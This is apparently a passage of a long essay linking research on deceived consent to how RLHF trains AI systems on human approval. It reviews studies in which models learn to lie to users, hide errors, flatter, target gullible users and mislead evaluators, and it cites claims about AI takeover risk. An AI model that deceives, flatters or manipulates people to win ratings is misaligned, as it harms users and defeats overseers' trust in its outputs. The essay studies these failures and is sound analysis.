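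People gave similar answers about other kinds of consent. In one story, Marvin will have ankle surgery only if his insurance covers it, and his doctor falsely says it does. The average rating for his consent was 67. It was 73 for people who bought a house after the seller lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let the police search his flat after they lied about what they were looking for. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check. Most of them again said the deceived person had consented.

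They were less sure when a man lied about having HIV. The average rating was 49 if he infected his partner and 54 if he didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings varied so widely that many people must have chosen numbers near one end of the scale or the other. The averages fell near the middle because people disagreed about whether the woman had consented, not because they agreed that she had partly consented.

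Perhaps people meant only that the person had said yes. To check this, Sommers asked 101 people about Sophia, who is having an operation on one foot and would like the surgeon to fix a bunion on the other, but only if her insurance covers it. In one version the surgeon tells her truthfully that it doesn't, and she says no. In the other he lies that it does, and she says yes. He fixes the bunion either way. People rated her consent at 8 out of 100 when she had refused and 42 when he had lied. They also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied (5.0 out of 7) than when she had refused (6.2).

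Sommers concludes that people think even a deceived "yes" makes the operation less wrong. That seems right, but the experiment also counts against the main finding. Sophia's average rating of 42 was below the midpoint, so people leaned towards saying she hadn't consented. When asked to vote as jurors, 60% said the surgeon who lied had committed battery, meaning he had deliberately touched her without authorisation, compared with 69% for the surgeon who ignored her refusal. The difference wasn't statistically significant. It is unclear why Sophia's rating was so much lower than Marvin's, since their doctors told the same lie.

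A comparison with threats gives better evidence that people meant more by "consent" than saying yes. Among 111 people, those who read about a woman deceived by a married man rated her consent at 76. Those who read about a woman who gave in because a man threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret rated hers at 31, even though both women agreed. Disapproval of the man doesn't explain the gap, because people in a pilot study had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong.

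### Why people say that a deceived person consented

Many of the people surveyed blamed the victim. One wrote that Marvin is "a big boy" who should have called his insurance company. But people could equally have blamed the woman in the threat case for telling a man her secret, and they still thought the threat undermined her consent.

Another possibility is that people confuse consenting with wanting. Someone who believes a lie may wholeheartedly want to go ahead, whereas someone under threat doesn't. Sommers tested this by asking 152 people to judge consent given under different lies. In one story, a man gets into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend, who thinks he is her boyfriend. She wants the sex at the time, but people rated her consent at only 26. They rated consent at 46 when the lie was about HIV and 79 when it was about being married.

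Sommers suspected that people care about whether a lie concerns the essence of the act. But the twin brother's lie might have seemed to undermine consent more only because most people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married. So in the last experiment, with 604 people, Sommers made the lie about the act matter less to the victim than the other lie. In one of the three stories, Brett volunteers for a demonstration examination because he wants to help medical students learn. The professor lies to him about either which part of his body will be examined or whether the students will learn anything. Brett cares more about whether the students learn. Yet people thought the lie about the body part undermined his consent more, and they judged the stories about a tattoo and a purchase the same way.

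These people would probably say Koch's patient consented to his death, because he knew he was going to die. That is a guess, since nobody in the stories agrees to die.

"Essence" may also be just another word for whatever people think consent requires. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a measure that doesn't mention consent by trying two linguistic tests of how people understand actions. Only the "by" test, not the "basically doing" test, predicted people's judgements about consent. The explanation therefore has some independent support, but that support depends on choosing the right test.

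Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) offer a different explanation in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*. They asked whether people require a good decision or just the ability to make one. Their first experiment, with 364 people, used stories about surgery, sex and a police search. On a 7-point scale of valid consent, the average rating was 6.0 for characters who thought carefully before saying yes, 6.4 for those who could have done so but didn't bother, and 4.8 for those who were incapable of it. In a second experiment, with 384 people, a character named Marvin agreed to surgery that was wrong for him, on impulse, under pressure from friends, without informing himself or out of superstition. His consent was rated about as valid as when he decided well, as long as he was capable of deciding well.

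This could explain why people accept deceived consent, because a lie leaves a person's ability to reason intact. It also conflicts with *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, which holds that a competent person who agrees freely must also understand what she is authorising. But none of the characters in these experiments was deceived, so Demaree-Cotton and Sommers offer this only as a possible explanation. It can't be complete, because the woman who mistook one twin for the other could also reason. For consent, people seem to require both the ability to reason and a correct belief about the main features of the act.

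Later studies qualify these findings. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, Langford, Demaree-Cotton and Johnston (2026) asked 225 people in Britain about Jane, who gives her frozen eggs to research. Participants rated her consent 6.5 out of 7 on average when she knew about the specific studies, 5.8 when she knew only the general area of research and 4.9 when she knew nothing about the research. So people do care about information, although some drop was almost inevitable because the rating partly measured whether Jane was "sufficiently informed". Even with no information, the average was above the midpoint. Nobody lied to Jane, so the study doesn't directly test the findings about deception.

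### What these judgements can show

The surveys show how people use the word "consent", and people may use it differently. The legal theorist Peter Westen distinguishes merely acquiescing from giving consent that has legal force. In 1992 a Texas grand jury refused to indict a man who had attacked a woman at knifepoint, apparently because several jurors thought she had consented by asking him to wear a condom. Westen suspects they had confused the two. Sommers replies that people in the surveys weren't making this mistake, or they would have said the threatened woman consented. Some people do use the word loosely, though. In *The Effect of Passively Viewing a Consent Campaign Video on Attitudes*, many participants counted "giving in" as consent.

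The studies also show that people separate whether someone consented from whether the other person acted wrongly. The clearest example is Demaree-Cotton and Sommers' third experiment. Jessica is in hospital when Sam, who cares only about the money, asks to sell a bracelet she treasures. She agrees, and he sells it to Melanie, who knows nothing about this. When Jessica was clear-headed but didn't think it over, people on average thought she had consented and Sam had acted wrongly. In this version, 57% said the bracelet now belonged to Melanie, compared with 81% when Jessica had thought carefully and 21% when medication had left her unable to think. The researchers excluded about half of the people recruited, mostly for failing simple checks, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

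People draw a similar line in business. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska surveyed 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about lies in negotiations. Respondents were generally more willing to call a lie immoral than to let the deceived party cancel the contract. So someone who says Koch's patient consented may still think the doctor did something terrible.

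When experts and the public disagree about a concept, *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* recommends asking what the concept is for. Consent settles what one person may do to another, but outsiders also use it to decide whether they should step in and whether a buyer like Melanie can keep what she bought. They need a test they can apply without knowing everyone's deal-breakers, and the ordinary test is fairly good for that. American contract law has a useful compromise, in which a contract obtained by fraud stands until the deceived person cancels it. Perhaps people who say the house buyers consented have something like this in mind. The compromise works tolerably well for a house with termites, but not for Koch's patient, who had no chance to cancel.

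A majority can't settle whether consent is valid. Sommers agrees, and points out that the ordinary standard is the same for everyone, whatever a particular person cares about. If the majority decided, strangers would draw the line for Victoria, which Dougherty rules out. The majority isn't always large, either. Depending on the story, between about an eighth and a half of the people surveyed denied that deceived agreement is real consent. The popular view may also protect deceivers. In separate work with Meirav Furth-Matzkin, Sommers found signs that victims of fraud don't pursue valid claims because they believe they consented to what they signed.

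Surveys matter more on Tilton and Ichikawa's theory, which holds that social convention partly determines what a person has agreed to. If nearly everyone takes a "yes" to cover some hidden fact, that is evidence that it does. But researchers would have to ask what people take a "yes" to cover, which is a different question from whether Ellen consented.

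## How an AI trained on approval can come to treat approval as permission

People in Sommers's surveys judged whether someone had consented. Developers who train AI systems on human ratings usually ask raters an easier question, such as which of two answers is better. Raters can answer it without considering permission.

### From ratings to behaviour

The usual method of training an AI on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two parts. In the first part, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a number, the reward. The gap between two answers' rewards predicts how people would choose between them.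 In the most common version, a one-point gap predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

In the second part, the language model writes more answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the kinds of answer that scored well more probable and the others less so. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal like this:

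maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π-base)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to question x, and E means the average over the answers the model gives. The last term penalizes moving away from the model that training started with. When β is large, the penalty is weak, so training pushes harder towards high reward.

This formula has no term for permission. A reward based on how much people like the result would rank the neighbour who pulled down the unwanted shed without permission above the dentist who had permission to use the dreaded drill.

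Raters can take permission into account. If they give an assistant lower ratings for deleting files without asking, training will make it do so less often. But permission then affects training only as one of the things raters like, and only when they notice that it is missing. Someone the system has talked into an outcome is unlikely to notice.

Software can handle permission separately from approval. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a customer-service agent can't cancel an order just because the customer has explained why they want to cancel. A separate program shows the customer the exact action and any consequences the customer must agree to, and the agent may act once the customer confirms. If the action or its consequences change, the customer has to confirm again. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) likewise records separately whether an agent finished its task and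 whether it had the authority to do so. These checks prevent a customer's satisfaction from counting as consent. But they don't show why the customer confirmed, so someone the agent had misled earlier in the conversation could still confirm.

### Ratings from a person whom the system has changed

The RLHF formula treats people's judgements as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its model includes both the state of the world and a person's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects the person's ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the system's actions may change the world, the state of mind or both, so the same person can rate the same event differently before and after an action.

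Suppose x is everything that happens, θ₀ is the person's state of mind before the system acts, and θ₁ is their state of mind afterwards. Training on ratings that people give afterwards amounts to this:

maximise E[R(x, θ₁)]

R is the rating the person gives. The system's behaviour affects both x and θ₁. It can therefore raise the average rating by producing better outcomes or by changing the person who judges them, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

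We would replace θ₁ with θ₀ to score by uninfluenced judgement, meaning what the person thought before the system influenced them. We would replace θ₁ with the state of mind the person would have if they knew the relevant truths, including how the system had influenced them, to score by informed judgement. Carroll and colleagues call scoring by θ₁ "final reward" and scoring by θ₀ "initial reward". Scoring by informed judgement is one version of what they call "privileged reward", where the designer picks one state of mind as the right one to judge from.

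Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If he rates each exposure as it happens, he gives the first −100 and each later one +100, so the system breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third. If he rates everything at the end, a single exposure puts the system ahead, because by then he is a believer and approves of it.

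Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to final reward, which they say gives "carte blanche for influence incentives". They admit that the comparison stretches the model somewhat, because it treats every word of an answer as a chance to shift the rater's opinion before the rater scores the whole. If we treat each answer as a single act, ordinary RLHF optimizes only one step ahead. That rules out gradual persuasion over many answers, but not flattery within a single answer.

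It also matters whether the person rating a conversation took part in it. When a company trains on its own users' thumbs-up, the people the system influences also score it. A paid rater who reads a stranger's conversation may be taken in by it too, but the stranger's delight doesn't directly affect the score.

### An honest answer and a pleasant lie

Omar takes tablets for epilepsy, and they make him tired. He asks a health assistant whether he still needs them. It could tell him that he does and suggest asking his doctor about a different drug. He would rate that answer 6, before or after the conversation. Or it could falsely tell him that he has outgrown his epilepsy and can stop. He would be delighted, throw the tablets away and rate the conversation 9. But beforehand, he would have rated stopping the tablets while he still had epilepsy at −10, and he still would if he knew the truth.

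| Whose judgement sets the reward | Honest answer | False reassurance | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar after the conversation | 6 | 9 | False reassurance |
| Omar before the conversation | 6 | −10 | Honest answer |
| Omar if he knew the truth | 6 | −10 | Honest answer |

Omar will change his mind when he has a seizure, but by then the company has his rating.

We can use the formula in Shapira and colleagues to calculate how strongly training would favour the lie. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e to the power of β times its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the model starts out lying 1% of the time and is otherwise honest, the three-point gap raises the lie to about 17% with β at 1, 80% with β at 2, and about 99% with β at 3. If the lie's reward were −10 instead, even a β of 1 would cut the lie to about one answer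 in a billion. A model that never told the lie would not learn it this way, because the formula only reweights answers that the model already gives.

Real reward models sometimes have such a gap. Shapira and colleagues gave them questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. On the others, selecting for high reward made the answers more truthful, so training on ratings doesn't always favour false answers.

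### How a harm comes to score well

The assistant got its 9 from Omar by hiding the harm. He still thought seizures were terrible but didn't know that he was going to have one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a more ordinary case, in which an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. When an installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear or suppress it. A rater who sees no message may assume that the assistant never tried the installation, which is better than a failure, so the hidden failure can score higher than the visible one.

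Lang and colleagues show that in such cases RLHF pushes an AI towards the behaviour that looks best to raters. They also prove that if that behaviour isn't really the best, then compared with the best behaviour it must make raters overestimate the result more, sacrifice real value so that raters underestimate the result less, or both. A doctoral student does the second by spending the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaving no time to plan next week's. The proof assumes raters who choose sensibly given what they believe. It also assumes unlimited data, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

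A system can also change what a person values. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat more healthily. Training the assistant on her later satisfaction could lead it to soothe her worries about her health rather than nag her about vegetables. She would then eat badly and feel fine about it, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Alice might still be content if she knew exactly what her diet is doing to her and how the assistant persuaded her. Her informed judgement would then agree with her rating, and only her uninfluenced judgement would count against the assistant. She would be in a similar position to Agnes, who had no false beliefs about the facts either.

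Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore separate beliefs from preferences, which the earlier model combines in θ. They point out that if we check only whether a system satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respects those people or has shaped what they want. They would limit how a system may change someone. For example, the person, looking back at the end, shouldn't prefer another course that was readily available. The contented Alice has no such preference, so this one can't protect her without their other limits, such as those on manipulation.

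The remaining route is to learn which people are easily swayed. Suppose that anyone who sees through the lie about epilepsy gives it a rating of −10. Telling it to everyone then beats honesty only if more than 84% of people believe it. If only 2% would believe it, honesty beats lying to everyone, but a system that could recognise those 2% and lied only to them would average 6.06 instead of 6. The gain is tiny, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on simulated users learned to pick out a vulnerable 2%. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would mostly see good ones.

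Personalisation makes this easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that a model which knows someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. It also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards something commercially or politically useful, then appears to serve their wishes.

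### Why nobody has to intend the deception

A model could learn to reassure Omar falsely without planning to deceive him. Perhaps it first produced the reassurance because cheerful medical advice was common in the text it learned from. Users liked it, and training made similar answers more likely. The model never had to represent the claim as false, or the false belief as a means to a better rating. Lang and colleagues therefore count a system as deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive.

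If consent depends on what Omar understood, the lack of intention makes little difference to whether he consented. He agreed to stop taking tablets that he thought he no longer needed. Intention matters more on Bromwich and Millum's account, which depends partly on what the liar had reason to think. A model may not have reasons to think anything in the sense they mean, so the account applies more easily to the company. Once its staff know that their ratings favour false reassurance, they have good reason to expect more of it, and they can't use Omar's rating of 9 to show that he accepted the result.

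A model that tells pleasing lies doesn't necessarily have any idea of permission. It may just act on expected approval in situations where a person would need consent. Saying that the model represents approval as permission is a stronger claim, because it means the model has some internal notion of what it is allowed to do and treats expected approval as enough to satisfy it. We can't tell which is true from ordinary training data, because people mostly approve of what they have permitted, so a model that had learned to follow approval would nearly always behave the same way as one that had learned to follow permission.

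To tell whether a model treats approval as permission, researchers would have to look at cases where it has one without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related question. It gives a model conflicting beliefs about what its developer intends and what the grader rewards, then tests which belief the model's behaviour follows.

We could adapt the method to permission. In one test, an agent learns that a woman has forbidden it to delete her old photographs but would love the tidy folder that deleting them would leave. In another, it learns that she has told it to delete them, knowing that losing them will make her sad. If the agent follows permission, it leaves the photographs alone in the first test and deletes them in the second, perhaps after checking with her. If it follows approval, it does the opposite. In a harder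 version, the agent could first try to persuade her to love tidy folders.

Even then, an agent that followed approval might represent permission correctly and ignore it. There would be stronger evidence that it treats approval as permission if it also said, when asked, that it had been free to delete the photographs because she would be pleased. That report could be wrong, so it would be better still to find that the same signal inside the model drives both its predictions of approval and its judgements about permission. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

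### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped to invent RLHF while working at OpenAI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, published by Forbes Australia, that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives systems an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people. Hinton said that producing "answers that humans like" is different from pursuing the goals people intended.

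Omar's example shows the gap between scoring well and helping. The gap should widen as the work gets harder to check, because a rater who can't tell whether an answer is right can rate only the impression it makes. The example doesn't show that a takeover is likely, which would take further claims about how capable these systems will become and whether they will pursue high scores over long stretches of work. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

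### The case for taking people at their word

Suppose Omar knows he still has epilepsy and tells the assistant that he would rather risk a seizure than feel exhausted every day. If the assistant worked against this decision because an earlier or wiser Omar would object, it would be treating him the way paternalistic doctors treated their patients. People who distrust paternalism can say that his stated approval, whatever its faults, at least comes from him. Any replacement for it would depend partly on the developer's opinion of what he ought to want.

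Carroll and colleagues show how badly the alternatives to training on approval can go, though they don't defend such training. In another version of Alice's story, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that served only her first judgement would enforce a wish she had given up, which they call "reward lock-in". Similarly, if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Serving early wishes can also make people miserable. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that served his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

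Informed judgement avoids some of these problems, but there is no simple way to find out what a person's informed judgement would be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single true set of preferences, and they see no reliable way for training to recover one from biased and changing feedback. This hardly matters for Omar, because whether he still has epilepsy is a medical question. There is no similar test for how much pleasure Alice should give up for her health. A company that answered for her would be like the elders who claim to know what Agnes would say if she saw clearly, except that it would be answering for millions of people.

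This is a good argument against disobeying people, but a much weaker one for training on whatever they approve of, because a developer can lower the reward for false reassurance without letting the assistant overrule Omar. If he has read somewhere that epilepsy wears off, the assistant can tell him that his doctor says otherwise and leave the decision to him. The assistant left him less of a choice when it lied to him, and refusing to count the approval it got that way takes no choice away from him.

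Deciding what to do is harder when a system changes someone's values. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the whole point of an educational or therapeutic chatbot. They also note that the numbers in Bob's example can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. The same numbers would fit a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

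L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have produced that judgement, and suggested that the person should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend this to every state of mind the system could bring about. Under their rule, the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever of these states they were in. If doing nothing scores 0, the honest answer to Omar passes and the lie fails. But the piano lessons fail too, because the boy hates the idea beforehand. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

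Asking people in advance would help with some of these cases. A smoker who asks an assistant to help her lose her taste for cigarettes has permitted it to change what she wants, much as volunteers in a placebo study can permit researchers to mislead them. Alice asked her assistant to help her eat well. Although she is content now, she never gave it permission to make her stop caring about her health.

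## What trained and deployed AI systems have done to win approval

Nobody has trained an assistant on a real user for months to see whether it would persuade her to stop caring about her health. Researchers have run similar experiments with simulated users, who can't be harmed.

### Training on users who reward bad answers

Williams and Carroll started with a small version of Llama 3, an open model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all situations. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

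In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told users the booking had gone through, or tried to discourage them from going by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like Omar, these users were happy only as long as they didn't know a particular fact.

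In another set, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to a drug, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. This case differs from Omar's, where the assistant planted the wish, because these users already had the wish when they came to the chatbot.

A third set comes closest to the pattern in the Sirius case. Users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the bad consequences, and users then went ahead much more often. It had changed their beliefs about a harm, and it was rewarded when they chose the harm and were satisfied afterwards. Williams and Carroll concede that this setup is unrealistic,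 since they had arranged for the harm to feel good.

The researchers also made the therapy users more varied. A few had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the rest could make up their own minds and gave sensible ratings. In this experiment, the assistant learned to pick out a vulnerable 2% of users. It could do so from other cues even when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible. The resulting model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Several of Google's Gemma 2 models showed similar harmful behaviour after training, so the problem wasn't limited to one system.

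The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such answers, so the ratings were built in. But nobody showed the assistant how to lie about a booking. It learned to do so from the ratings, even though its safety training discouraged it. We can't learn from a simulation how many real people would reward such answers, or how strongly.

### What the trained model wrote about its reasons

Williams and Carroll also had one of the therapy models write its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it answered. They gave it the same user twice, once with gullible traits and once with independent ones, and compared what it wrote.

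In its scratchpad, the model almost always justified its harmful answers to the gullible user by appealing to that user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Paternalistic doctors reasoned the same way, and most of their defenders didn't claim that the patient had consented. If we take the scratchpad at face value, the model learned a bad argument for paternalism rather than the idea that approval is permission.

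But earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning, such as this scratchpad, may not reflect how it reaches an answer. Although training had never rewarded the scratchpad, the model used it to justify whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. Williams and Carroll compare this to motivated reasoning in people. The conversations also never included a case where approval and permission conflicted, as the test with the old photographs would, so they can't show which of the two the model was following.

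### Convincing people who were trying to be accurate

Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested real people and paid them to get the answer right.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked and could run their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

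The researchers trained a model on the reading task twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model imitated careful human judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to a public website that compares chatbots.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
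|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, website preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In all three cases, the models' answers became more convincing but barely more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

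The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The reading models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the passage and built consistent arguments for the wrong choice. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose that rule after watching students check programs and seeing that they relied mostly on simple tests.

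The study shows with real people what the arithmetic about 200 outcomes showed in theory. It isn't about consent, because the evaluators weren't agreeing to anything that would happen to them. The models also misled these evaluators even though none of them had supplied the ratings used in training.

The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), and they would surely have done better with an hour. But raters who work for AI companies also have limited time, and many of the answers they judge are harder to check than a reading exercise. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, so the results are limited evidence about current systems, though stronger models are unlikely to be worse at finding a convincing argument.

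### Flattery and persuasion with real people

Later experiments tested how flattery affects its recipients. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

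The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to an AI about a real quarrel of their own. Afterwards, those who had talked to a flattering AI were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

These experiments fill a gap left by Williams and Carroll because they randomly assigned real people to different AIs. The flattering AI changed how participants judged their own conduct, and they approved of that AI more than other participants approved of the blunter one. A company that trained on their ratings would be rewarding that change in judgment. But the researchers had set the AI to flatter, so the experiments don't show that training on ratings produced the flattery. The experiments also concerned unresolved quarrels,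 which are much less serious than irreversible harm.

AI systems can also persuade without flattery. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The researchers were trying to change minds rather than win high ratings, but accuracy fell even though no one asked for falsehoods. The same could happen when a model learns that pleasing answers score well.

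AI can also change people's minds for the better. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a version of GPT-4 talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. These conversations induced beliefs in the same sense that the dentist's warning does. Someone who agreed to a vaccination after such a conversation would probably understand it better than before, and the chatbot's involvement would not weaken her consent.

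### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the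 system's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse.

OpenAI named user feedback as a likely cause of GPT-4o's flattery, and it had little reason to exaggerate the role of its own training. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But OpenAI didn't publish figures for how much each change to the model contributed, so we can't say that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery.

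The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive signals, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The users who liked OpenAI's update were poor judges of its flattery, since the flattery may have won them over. A company can't use approval to check whether a model has learned to win approval by the wrong means. OpenAI's own staff treated approval as good enough, and their decision can be explained without a theory of what the model had learned about permission. Users had said that they liked some conversations, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted an assistant that would make them angrier.

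### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments can show what flattery does, and the GPT-4o episode shows that flattery can reach the public, but neither shows how often ordinary conversations distort what people believe or value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked.

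One study used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for ones in which users handed Claude their moral judgements or their personal decisions or actions. The study calls this the potential for distortion, because a conversation seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

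About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three kinds, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

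The false belief usually began as the user's own suspicion, and Claude agreed with it. Some users thought that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and asked whether they were crazy. Claude sometimes answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then built a larger suspicion on that answer. It is hard to say who caused the final belief, but if a model predictably turns a vague worry into a firm conviction, it has induced that conviction, even though the worry came from the user.

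About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most expressed no regret. In about one conversation in 5,500, the user had acted in a way that seemed contrary to their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

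The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had come to believe something false. But conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, got a thumbs-up far less often than average.

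A natural explanation is that the second group had found out they were misled and were giving something like an informed judgement, while the believers still held the belief when they gave their ratings. Part of the contrast comes from the method, though, because the researchers often identified the second group by their regret, and someone who has just typed "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The more telling result is therefore that the believers were more satisfied than the average user even though they had been misled.

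The ratings can't show that people preferred the distortion itself, because each rating covers a whole conversation, only some users leave one, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether newer models, different users or greater trust in Claude explained the rise.

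Sharma and colleagues also mention a more charitable reading, that many people may simply want to hand over some decisions. A woman who can't face writing to her ex-husband may ask for a draft, send it unchanged and be grateful. She has used her own authority, like the patient who says "talk to my son". To tell her apart from someone the assistant has pushed, we would need to know what she wanted before the conversation and what she would think of it after a calm week, and a log of one conversation contains neither.

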